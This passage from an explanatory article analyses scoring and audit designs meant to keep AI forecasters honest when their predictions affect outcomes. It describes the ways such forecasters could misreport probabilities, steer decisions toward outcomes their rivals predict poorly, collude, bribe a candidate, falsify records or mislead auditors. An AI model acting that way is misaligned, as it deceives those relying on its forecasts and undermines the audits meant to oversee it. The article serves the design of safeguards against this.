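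Copies also have the same blind spots. If both mistakenly believe that the extra care is harmful, the hospital withholds it, and no outcome ever shows that they were wrong. The trading experiment with ten agents based on one model suggests this worry is realistic. Models from different companies would catch more of each other's mistakes, but they would also know different things, which gives each a reason to steer towards decisions whose outcomes its rival predicts worst. Hudson hopes that equally capable models will find such opportunities too rare and too hard to identify to be worth pursuing, but he doesn't expect this to last as models become very powerful. He spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

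### Fixed pay and audits

Chan adds an auditor who may catch a forecaster misreporting. In his model, the chance of getting caught grows with the difference between the report and the true probability, and a forecaster who gets caught is penalized.

Adding audits to a proper score reduces misreporting but never eliminates it. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and publishing a forecast moves it halfway to the forecast. Under the Brier score alone, the best report is 100%. If the chance of getting caught is the square of the misreport, a penalty of 1 lowers the best report to 80%, a penalty of 10 to 71%, and a penalty of 100 to 70.1%. Chan proves that no finite penalty lowers the best report to exactly 70%. As the misreport shrinks, the gain from it falls in proportion to its size, but the chance of getting caught falls with the square, so a small enough misreport still benefits the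 forecaster.

Forecasters do best by reporting honestly if the organiser pays them a fixed salary, minus a penalty for failing an audit, instead of paying for accuracy. Influencing the event then earns them nothing, and every misreport adds to the risk of a penalty.

This design makes the auditor's job difficult. In this model, the auditor is more likely to catch a lie the further it is from the true probability, but an auditor who knew that probability wouldn't need the forecast. In practice, an auditor could at most check whether a forecaster published what it privately believed, for example by demanding a bank's internal documents. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, or how to detect a false forecast that looks as plausible as the true one. Documents can also mislead an auditor, as essays can mislead graders. A salary that depends only on sincerity also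 gives the forecaster no reason to do any research.

### Scores collected and forecasts lost

The table compares the designs over 100 decisions, with a hiding rate of 1%.

| Design | Outcomes scored | Can people use the forecast? | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forecasts | 1 on average | Yes, in 99 cases, as a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it | No other forecaster fills the gap |
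| Conditional forecasts with random choice | 100, for one action each | Yes, but they must sometimes act against it | Every action stays possible |
| Two forecasters with zero-sum scores | 100, for one action each | Yes, always | Both know the same things and don't collude |
| Fixed pay and audits | None | Yes, always | The auditor can recognise a misreport |

Zero-sum scoring looks best on the two middle columns, but outsiders can't easily check whether its condition holds. Random choice has the strongest guarantee and suits decisions where a wrong choice does little harm, such as which of two headlines a website should show. Hidden forecasts suit an organisation that asks many questions and can do without a few of the answers. Audits could supplement any of the other designs, though nobody has yet shown how to carry them out for AI systems.

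None of the designs stops a forecaster from changing the event by means other than its prediction. A commenter on Hudson's post imagines an election in which one forecaster bribes Bob to drop out and predicts that Alice will win, while every other forecaster expects Bob to win. If a rival gave Bob a 99% chance, the briber's zero-sum reward is 0.98, compared with zero for agreeing with the rival. Hudson accepts the point and replies that a predictive model can only make predictions by default. That no longer holds for an AI agent with internet access.

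The designs also change how much a forecaster gains by tampering. Hiding 99% of the scores makes most tampering useless, unless the forecaster can find out before the event which forecasts count. Choosing actions at random makes tampering more rewarding when the action is rare, because a falsified record counts 100 times as much if the action had a 1% chance of being chosen. Paying for patients' survival rewards a forecaster equally for saving lives and for altering the death records. Under fixed pay, the forecaster's reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so the records worth falsifying are the ones the auditor reads.
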